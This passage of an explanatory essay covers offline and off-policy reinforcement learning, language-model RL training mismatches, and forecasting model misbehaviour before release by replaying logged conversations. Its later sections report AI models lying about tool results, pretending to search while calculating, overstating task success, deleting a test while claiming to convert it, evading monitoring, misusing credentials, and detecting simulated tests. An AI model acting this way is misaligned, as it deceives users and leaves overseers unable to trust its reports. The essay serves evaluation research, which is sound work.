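2. In each situation, it proposes several actions.
3. Another network may adjust each proposal, but only within a fixed limit.
4. The policy takes the proposal with the highest predicted value.
5. During training, two networks predict each value, and the update gives more weight to the lower prediction.

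With one proposal and no adjustment, this is behaviour cloning. With unlimited proposals and adjustments, it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task, though behaviour cloning did better than BCQ when all the data came from an expert. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to the rest of its actions. Cloning and the standard reinforcement learning methods did poorly on this data. BCQ clearly beat the demonstrator, so it could separate good actions from bad ones.

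Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a version of their method without neural networks does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged situation. The proof requires a deterministic environment, where one record shows everything that an action can lead to. The maintenance crew's machines aren't deterministic. If the log had only one record of keeping a good machine, and that machine didn't wear, the method would calculate values as if good machines never wore out.

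Results with neural networks were less reliable than these experiments suggest. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had produced the data, existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy. To stay close to the logged actions, a learner also needs a good model of them, which is difficult to learn if the log mixes several policies.

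### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and change the values instead. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each logged situation, it is α times

log(sum over actions of exp(Q(s,a))) − average Q of the logged actions,

where Q(s,a) is the predicted value and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest predicted value, so the penalty is large when some action looks much better than the logged ones.

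Suppose the predicted values are 1 for the logged action and 3 for an unlogged one. The penalty is 3.13 − 1 = 2.13 times α, and training lowers the unlogged value while raising the logged one. If the unlogged value falls to −1 and the logged value stays at 1, the penalty drops to 0.13 times α. The ordinary part of the loss limits how far the logged value can move, because it fits that value to real rewards, but nothing in the log raises the unlogged value again.

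Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the predicted value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value, though the predicted value of a single action can still be too high. The proofs cover exact tables of values and some simpler models, but not deep networks in general, so the researchers checked the bound in simulation. The table shows predicted minus true values for three logs from the hopping robot. Taking the lowest prediction of several networks is a common precaution against overestimation, and BEAR keeps the policy near the logged actions.

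| Log | CQL | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium policy | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Only CQL's predictions were below the true values. Using several networks as a precaution failed badly, probably because networks trained on the same log can make the same errors.

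The effect on performance depended on the log. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, CQL scored 109.9 when trained on the hopper's expert data, and behaviour cloning scored 109.0. When trained on a mixture of random and expert data, CQL scored 110.5, and the best competitor scored 11.1. In the largest mazes, CQL scored about 15 and all the others scored zero. No method learned to move an object with a simulated robot hand from human demonstrations. The published table lists identical scores for the competitors on two different logs of a walking robot, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong.

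### The guarantee behind pessimism

CQL is an example of pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious estimate rather than the best guess. In the earlier example, suppose the learner subtracts a margin from each action's observed success rate. The margins are large enough that, with 95% confidence, every action's true rate is within its margin of the observed rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.64 for an action with ten records and 0.06 for one with 1,000. The well-logged action then has a cautious estimate of 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54. A rarely logged action's estimate is at most 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, even if all ten records are successes, so the pessimistic learner correctly chooses the well-logged action.

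This works in general. Let m be an action's margin, and compare the chosen action with any other action b. If all the true values lie within their margins, then

true value of chosen action ≥ its estimate − its m ≥ estimate of b − m of b ≥ true value of b − 2 × m of b.

The middle step holds because the learner chose the action with the highest cautious estimate. The possible loss therefore depends on how well the log covers b, and not on the uncertainty about other actions. Over several decisions, the margins add up along the trajectories of the comparison policy. The learned policy is nearly as good as any policy that the log covers well (one with a small concentrability coefficient), even if the log covers most other policies badly. A learner without pessimism generally needs a log that covers every policy it might consider.

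*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) shows that, for a class of linear problems, its pessimistic algorithm matches the theoretical limit for any method, except for factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

A pessimistic learner can also reject good actions. It would reject one of the rarely logged actions even if that action succeeded 90% of the time. Penalties can also make value estimates lower than the data justify. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by using several consecutive logged rewards in each update, which keeps the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's values. On D4RL, the standard set of simulated tasks that Kumar and colleagues also used, they report better results than methods that use one reward at a time.

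### Situations that the log lacks

CQL's penalty lowers the values of unlogged actions only in logged situations. Kumar and colleagues note that the finished policy may still encounter new situations in use, and the penalty does not determine what it should do there.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested methods that first learn values and then train a policy to use them, varying the amount of data for each stage in eight simulated environments. The policies were often already close to the best possible in situations like those in the log. Their failures came from unfamiliar situations, which were a major limit on performance. Adding data from a worse policy could therefore help if it covered more situations. Continuing to adjust the policy with the learned values while it was in use also improved results.

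How the policy used the values also mattered, often more than how the method learned them. One common approach copies logged actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. Another looks for high-value actions and penalises departures from the log. The second approach did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. With the same value-learning method, it scored 131 on a running robot, while weighted copying scored 78. Weighted copying is safer in principle because it can only imitate what is in the log, but here it missed much of the available improvement.

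Park and colleagues advise collecting data with wide coverage whenever possible, although all of their tests were simulations.

### Language models and learned rewards

In some reinforcement learning methods for language models, such as the widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each gets a score. A response's advantage is its score minus the prompt's average score. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage.

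The score often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. Training then searches for high-scoring responses and finds some that the reward model overrates. This is the optimiser's curse again, called over-optimisation in this setting.

The usual protection is a KL penalty. Instead of the average score alone, training maximises

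average score − β × (KL divergence of the new model from the starting model).

The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(score / β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model can give three answers. A useful answer has a starting probability of 50% and a score of 1, a useless one has 49.9% and a score of 0, and a nonsensical one has 0.1% and a mistaken score of 5.

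| β | Useful answer | Nonsense | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 68% | 7% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 84% | 4.34 | 5.4 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, but the share of useful answers rises at first and then collapses. With no penalty, the model would always answer with nonsense. The best β depends on how wrong the reward model is about rare responses, which the developer usually doesn't know.

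Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score eventually fell.

Two later approaches try to remove the cause. For mathematics and programming, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs the code, although this covers only what someone thought to test. Where people's preferences are still necessary, training can be pessimistic about the learned reward. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward and value models and reduces the discount factor where the predicted values disagree most, so that distant rewards count for less there. The paper reports strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with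 as few as ten preference questions, but it doesn't test language models.

### Why fresh training data are off-policy

The method above assumes that the current model wrote the responses. Even when the data are only minutes old, this is rarely quite true.

One reason to train on another policy's data is speed. Generating text takes up most of the training time, so many systems let one group of machines generate responses while another updates the model. The generating machines use an older copy of the model until the next synchronisation, and their responses are called stale. *COPC* (2026) reports steps 1.7 times as fast as those of a method that waits for every response.

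The other reason is that the two groups of machines use different software. A 2025 report by Yao and colleagues showed that a widely used sampling program and a widely used training program give different token probabilities for the same model, according to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026). The two programs round numbers differently and do calculations in a different order. The gap grows if the sampler is quantised, meaning it stores numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory.

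Other mismatches come from how developers connect the programs. The sampler may leave out unlikely tokens but report probabilities as if it had not. Converting a response to text and back may split it into different tokens. Holding back long responses until a later update also changes the mix of data. Li and colleagues point out that better engineering can remove all three.

Small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long response. If the training program gives each token 1.01 times the sampler's probability, the ratio for a response of 1,000 tokens is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. Usually the differences partly cancel. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varied independently with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the product would typically be off by a factor of only 1.4, and 1,000 responses weighted by their ratios would give about as much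 information as 905 equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 0.05, they would give about as much as 82.

Even a small mismatch between the model and the sampler can push training in the wrong direction if it isn't corrected. Suppose two tokens are equally good, and the model gives each a probability of 50%, but the sampler picks the first 60% of the time. If the text so far usually leads to above-average scores, both tokens get positive advantages, and the first gets them more often because it is sampled more often. Training then raises the first token's probability even though it is no better than the second. If the text so far usually leads to below-average scores, training lowers it. Li and colleagues call this effect "drift".

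### Clipped and truncated weights

Importance weights for whole responses would correct the mismatch, but they can be as large as 21,000, so practical methods limit them. Let p be the current model's probability of a token and q the sampler's.

**Truncated importance sampling** multiplies each token's contribution by p/q, capped at a value such as 2. In the example of drift, the weights are 0.5 / 0.6 and 0.5 / 0.4, and the two tokens' effects cancel as they should. The cap reintroduces some drift for rare tokens whose ratios exceed it. Token weights also don't correct for the fact that the earlier part of the response came from the sampler.

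**Clipping** comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to the trust-region method TRPO. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference version, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of

ρ × A and (ρ limited to between 0.8 and 1.2) × A.

Suppose a token's reference probability is 10%. If A is positive, the token stops affecting training once the new policy's probability for it rises to 12%. If A is negative, the token stops affecting training once that probability falls to 8%. But if A is negative and ρ is already 5, the smaller of the two terms is the unlimited one, so the token gets its full weight of 5.

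**Sequence-level ratios** are computed over the whole response. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes GSPO, which multiplies the token ratios together, takes the nth root for a response of n tokens, and clips the result. With the root, 1,000 token ratios of 1.01 give 1.01 instead of about 21,000. This keeps training stable, but the adjusted ratio is no longer the importance weight that would correct the mismatch between the two policies.

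The next table applies these rules to a four-token response with ratios of 1.1, 0.9, 5 and 1, assuming for simplicity that the sampler is also PPO's reference.

| Rule | Weights on the four tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole-response importance weight | 4.95 for all |
| Token weights with a cap of 2 | 1.1, 0.9, 2, 1 |
| PPO, good response | 1.1, 0.9, 0, 1 |
| PPO, bad response | 1.1, 0.9, 5, 1 |
| Length-adjusted ratio, before clipping | 1.49 for all |

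A fixed cap of 2 also misses mismatches on tokens that the sampler gave a high probability. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a token with a sampler probability of 90% can never have a ratio above 1.11, however wrong the sampler was. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures the mismatch as a difference in log-odds, which varies much less with the token's probability. A log-odds difference of 0.5 gives a ratio of about 1.64 at a sampler probability of 1% but only 1.04 at 90%. Limiting this difference therefore caps the ratio more tightly for high-probability tokens. The method had the highest average on five benchmarks in tests with three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token and have especially large mismatches.

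*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* also describes M2PO, which leaves out the tokens with the most extreme ratios in a batch until the average squared weight of the batch's remaining tokens is below a threshold.

### How training collapses, and what repairs it

Li and colleagues compared several corrections on two small Qwen3 models, each trained for 40 updates on number puzzles with a reward of 1 or −1. In one condition, a quantised sampler ran the current model. In another, an accurate sampler ran the original model throughout. The table shows results for the smaller model. Deviation is the KL divergence between the final model and one trained without mismatch, divided by the divergence between two models trained separately without mismatch. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without mismatch.

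| Correction | Quantised: deviation | Quantised: accuracy | Stale: deviation | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0% |
| Truncated importance weights | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Centering | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Weights and centering | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Centering removes the drift directly by subtracting the average push that the sampler's choices would give if all tokens were equally good. It was enough for the quantised sampler but not for the stale one, and no correction brought the stale condition close to 46.5%. The accuracy test had only 64 problems, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the failures in the right half of the table are too large to be chance.

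PPO did badly partly because its reference was the model just before each update, so the clip limited each step but not the growing distance from the sampler. Li and colleagues note that PPO worked with stale data in earlier experiments by Marek and Ryabinin, and attribute the difference to the choice of reference.

To explain the other results, Li and colleagues calculate each token's probability a third time, using the training program but the sampler's older model. This separates the part of the gap caused by the software from the part caused by the age of the data. In their runs, the software part stayed about the same size, but the age part grew because a biased update moved the model further from the sampler, which made the next update more biased.

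Importance weights interrupt this cycle only while enough of the records still carry substantial weight. In the larger model, they stopped working at the 11th update, when the effective sample size fell below half the number of records. Li and colleagues therefore combine centering for the software part with clipping for the age part, and update the sampler to the current model whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold. With a stale sampler, the deviation stayed within twice the normal variation between runs for both models. Refreshing the sampler also prevented collapses that occurred with clipping alone. A KL divergence measured on the sampler's text did not reveal those collapses, because that text lacked the situations created by the changed model's own outputs.

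*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that their method isn't always possible, because a system may no longer have the older version of the model that the third calculation needs. Without it, the ratio mixes the two kinds of mismatch, and nobody can tell how much each contributes.

Papers disagree about whether the software part stays constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch grows during training and that long runs can still collapse even with importance weights. It proposes lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) on a schedule. The findings may be compatible, since 40 updates could be too few for the growth to show.

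The learning rate also affects how much staleness training can tolerate. In experiments with Llama models, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that training without special corrections became unstable once staleness multiplied by the learning rate exceeded a roughly constant limit. Doubling the staleness therefore requires about half the learning rate, which cancels some of the time saved by training asynchronously. In the runs that collapsed, a higher learning rate brought the collapse sooner, but more staleness did not.

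Stale data can also distort the advantage estimates, and token ratios don't correct this. Suppose a model has learned to finish a certain kind of calculation, but the old copy that wrote the response usually failed at it. The first steps of that calculation then get a low score, although the current model would have completed it. *COPC* limits the token updates and also applies clipped weights to the advantage estimates. It reports better and more stable training on mathematics with tools and on search tasks. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes discarding the stalest responses, but if long responses are usually the oldest, this would also leave the model with fewer of them to learn from.

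### When does training stop at the right policy?

Most of this evidence comes from trial and error. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask the more basic question of whether training on another policy's data would leave a model unchanged if it were already the best possible policy.

Without any correction, it often would not. Suppose three answers appear in the log with the following frequencies. The average score is 0.402, and the push on each answer is its frequency times its advantage.

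| Answer | Share of the log | Score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.0 | +0.006 |
| B | 49% | 0.8 | +0.195 |
| C | 50% | 0 | −0.201 |

A is the best answer, but training pushes B up more than 30 times as hard because B is so common in the log. The model ends up always answering B, even if it started out strongly preferring A.

Cao and colleagues consider updates that give each response a single weight and subtract a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt. They prove that such an update can leave the best policy unchanged in only two ways. One is to use the response's full importance weight, at least where the advantage isn't zero, but this is impractical for long text. A length-adjusted ratio doesn't meet this condition. The proof doesn't cover updates that weight each token separately.

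The second way is to use a KL penalty and the right baseline. Define a response's adjusted score as

score − β × log(new model's probability / starting model's probability).

In the earlier example with β = 1, the best solution gives the useful answer a probability of 67.7%, so its adjusted score is 1 − log(0.677 / 0.5) = 0.70. The useless answer and the nonsense also have adjusted scores of 0.70, so every advantage is zero and training stops, no matter how often each answer appears in the log. The baseline can be the average adjusted score of the logged responses to the same prompt, which is close to what GRPO uses. GRPO applies the penalty and scales the advantages differently, so the proof covers only a variant of it.

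The log still matters, because the guarantee for a limited amount of data requires it to cover every policy the model might become. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by a small constant δ weakens this requirement. This gives every logged response an extra positive push of size δ, which is the same as adding some behaviour cloning. They prove that this works as a form of pessimism, so that under further conditions the trained model does nearly as well as any policy the log covers. δ should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts in the log.

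The KL penalty also changes the goal. In the example, the best solution still gives nonsense 7% of the time, because the reward model scores nonsense too highly and the penalty only partly offsets the error. The argument also assumes that the chosen token fully determines the next situation. This is true when a model only extends its own text, but not when it searches the web or uses a tool with unpredictable results. The adjusted scores are then no longer equal for every response, and training may move away from the best policy.

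## Can old conversations predict how a new language model will behave?

A company about to replace one language model with another has a log of the old model's conversations and wants to know how often the new model will misbehave. Importance sampling is little help, because the weights multiply over every token of a response. But unlike a hospital, the company can run the new model on old conversations without showing users the replies, and use another model to grade them. The log contains no results for these replies, but the grader can often identify abusive or false ones from the text alone.

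The log still lacks the conversations that users will have with the new model. OpenAI has published the most detailed attempt to measure how much this matters.

### Replaying a conversation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
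2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading instructions to real replies and compares the rates.

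The forecast combines situations from the behaviour policy (the old model) with actions from the target policy (the new model). The same shortcut gave far too high a prediction in the maintenance example, where the new policy changed the mix of machines. The forecast is accurate if the new model faces nearly the same conversations as the old one.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Software first removed identifying details, and the sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

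The researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading and could read the models' reasoning as well as their replies.

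The same grader scores both the simulated and the real replies, so a close match shows only that the forecast predicted the grader's scores. If the grader missed half of all deception in both sets, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate was twice as high.

### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

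Challenging prompts were available for nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over the three successive releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and challenging prompts 9 times, which is little better than chance.

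Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The next table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Old model's rate | Forecast | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
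| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and a developer who relied on the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted a large drop from the old rate, but the real rate more than tripled. The gap is too large to be chance, since 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 and three or four at the predicted rate of 1.7.

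Deployment simulation was closer than the assumption that nothing would change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed number of cases, so large errors about common faults count most. The simulation improved on the no-change assumption most for lying about tools, and did worst against it for fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

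OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over the releases studied. For GPT-5.4, the old rates were also wrong by a median factor of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so any method that distinguishes common faults from rare ones will do well. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates.

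The researchers emphasise the categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of these 11. But the old rate is off by at least that factor in all 11 by definition, so this comparison is limited to the cases where it does worst. In the categories that changed less, the simulation was closer in only 3 of 9, and a developer can't know before release which group a category will fall into. The evidence for predicting the direction of large changes is stronger, because challenging prompts had the same opportunity to get the direction right.

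### When the forecasts were made

The main results for GPT-5.4 use forecasts that the researchers registered after the model's release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. According to the paper's appendix, they registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. OpenAI's summary says more simply that it registered the predictions in advance.

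After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes. One had made the challenging-prompts method look worse than it was. The other, a typing error that put the old rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, had favoured the simulation. Before the corrections, the simulation was closer to the outcome than challenging prompts in 8 of 9 categories, and afterwards in 6. The result remained statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say it no longer counts as a confirmed prediction. With the original March forecasts, the p-value was 0.13. None of the three versions showed a significant advantage over the old rate.

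### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these two causes by replaying people's conversations with it, using GPT-5.4 again to generate the replies.

- **Environment error** is the difference between that replay and the rate in real use. The model and the conversations are the same, so only the simulated environment can cause a systematic difference.
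- **Conversation error** is the difference between replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and replaying it on GPT-5.2's. The model and the environment are the same, and only the starting conversations differ.

The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel. If the environment makes a forecast too low by a factor of 3 and the old conversations make it too high by a factor of 2, the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

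The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated simulated replies differently from the real product, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the 2.5 figure comes from a single case, in which one model replaced a similar one.

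The choice of conversations also matters. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI also changed its models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

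### Errors that build over several replies

The candidate writes only one reply in each simulated conversation. If the sampled message is the user's tenth, the old model wrote all nine earlier replies. In real use, the candidate would have written those replies, and the user would have responded to them. The simulation therefore can't show a problem that the candidate creates in one reply and makes worse in the next.

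Suppose the old model never makes a certain false claim, while the candidate introduces it in 1% of replies and then defends it in every later reply. In the simulation, the candidate always replies to a conversation that doesn't yet contain the claim, so the claim appears in 1% of its replies. In real conversations the errors accumulate, as they do for a copied policy that never recovers from its first mistake. The claim would affect an average of 5.3% of replies in conversations of ten replies, and 22% in conversations of 50.

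Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several replies in preliminary experiments. The error decomposition also suggests that any effect that built up over several turns was limited for ordinary chats and a modest change of model. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and its users' reactions to them, so the factor of 2.5 already includes this effect. However, a developer can measure it only after release, and it may be larger when the new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, or when users change how they work with it.

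### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by editing files, running programs or sending requests over a network. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result determines what the agent sees next. A replay therefore needs a result for every call the candidate makes, including calls the old agent never made. Giving the candidate the real tools would be dangerous, because it could delete files or leak data during the test.

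In a separate experiment, the researchers used another language model to simulate the results. They started from about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had assigned to coding agents, and gave the simulator four aids.

1. The record of the original task lets it return the same result when the candidate makes the same call. It also helps to reproduce temporary faults such as a lost connection.
2. A copy of the program code as it was at the time lets it actually run many commands, in isolation from live systems.
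3. A database of earlier tool calls shows what the results of similar calls look like.
4. Read-only access to network services lets it look up information without changing anything.

In a test of the simulation's realism, GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. The same simulation predicted that its successor, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories.

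These results depend on how similar the two agents are. If the candidate runs the same commands as its predecessor, the simulator can mostly copy the log. Williams and colleagues note that the log helps less when the candidate takes a very different path, which is the coverage problem again. The realism test shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't spot the difference, and a more capable model might. OpenAI later acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that inconsistent tool results can reveal a simulation and change how the model behaves.

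### Learned environments and similar responses

A learned world model, which uses the log to simulate the environment, can also replace the real tools. For a chatbot, it would have to write the user's next message. Simulating several turns can reveal problems that build up over a conversation, but the simulation's own errors build up too. The log contains only the results of the old agent's commands, so the world model's predictions have the least data behind them where the candidate behaves differently. OpenAI's tool simulator partly avoids this problem because it can run a command on the real code instead of predicting the result.

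Off-policy evaluation based on optimal transport uses the log more directly, without simulation. Optimal transport matches the items in two collections so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. OTROPE, by Xiang and colleagues, applies this matching to the meanings of responses.

For example, suppose the old model answered 80% of refund requests by telling users to phone and 20% by giving them a link. Of the users told to phone, 50% were satisfied, compared with 90% of those given a link. If the new model gives a link 80% of the time and tells users to phone the other 20%, matching by meaning would estimate a satisfaction rate of about 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, regardless of how either model words its answers. Deployment simulation would need a grader to guess whether users were satisfied, while matching by meaning uses their recorded reactions.

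But two replies with similar meanings can have very different results. If the new model's link contained one wrong character, the reply would look almost identical to the logged ones, and the estimate would still be 0.82. A grader that tried the link would find the error. Matching also fails when the new model gives a kind of answer that the old one never gave. Replay is therefore better suited to faults that are visible in a reply, and matching to results that only users can supply. Agents that take many steps usually have to be tested in a simulated environment, and how realistic it is limits how accurate the forecast can be.

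### Can outsiders do the same with public conversations?

Normally, only the company that runs a chatbot has its recent logs. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance, but a developer would want stronger evidence before choosing a model.

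*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. It found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is a wide margin, but the rates themselves ranged over a factor of about 10,000. Within each category, the predicted and real rankings of the five models had an average correlation of 0.57. The replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the old conversations came from models without this habit. A replay can therefore reveal a new model's faults even if the log contains no examples of them.

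The forecasts failed where use has changed most since 2023. For the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but this mattered less. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and related faults from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

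A public dataset also makes it possible to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial tests of dangerous behaviour, the two rankings were almost the same. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks or because Petri's scores mostly reflect common faults, such as poor judgement about refusals. They had no access to the other companies' logs, so they couldn't check those companies' rates of misaligned replies against real use.

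More recent public logs of agents may help fill the gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some of them from the public dataset SWE-chat. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. These rates describe the agents that produced the logs. To forecast a new agent's behaviour, someone would have to replay the sessions with it, which would require each project's code as it was at the time.

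### Failures too rare to appear

A sample can't measure failures that are too rare to appear in it. In a replay of a million conversations, a failure that occurs once in ten million has only about a 10% chance of appearing. If a failure doesn't appear in n replies, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. For 200,000 replies, that is 1.5 per 100,000. A service that sends 100 million replies a day could therefore have up to 1,500 cases a day of a failure that its developer never saw in testing. OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

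The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They assume that the audit finds any fault that appears at least ten times. A fault with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so they conclude that no new fault occurred at a higher rate. This conclusion depends on their assumption about the audit. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit, applied retrospectively to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common fault.

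Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling applied to situations instead of actions. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations overall, but only in a recognisable group that makes up one conversation in 1,000. Within that group, it occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Replaying 100,000 conversations from the group would show about ten failures, and giving each a weight of 0.001 would recover the overall rate. This requires knowing which group to sample, and no weighting helps if the failure depends on a new ability that no old conversation would lead the model to use.

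For such cases, OpenAI also uses agents that search for failures by changing a task, watching what the model does and trying again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records after losing data. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur in ordinary use.

### Do models behave differently when tested?

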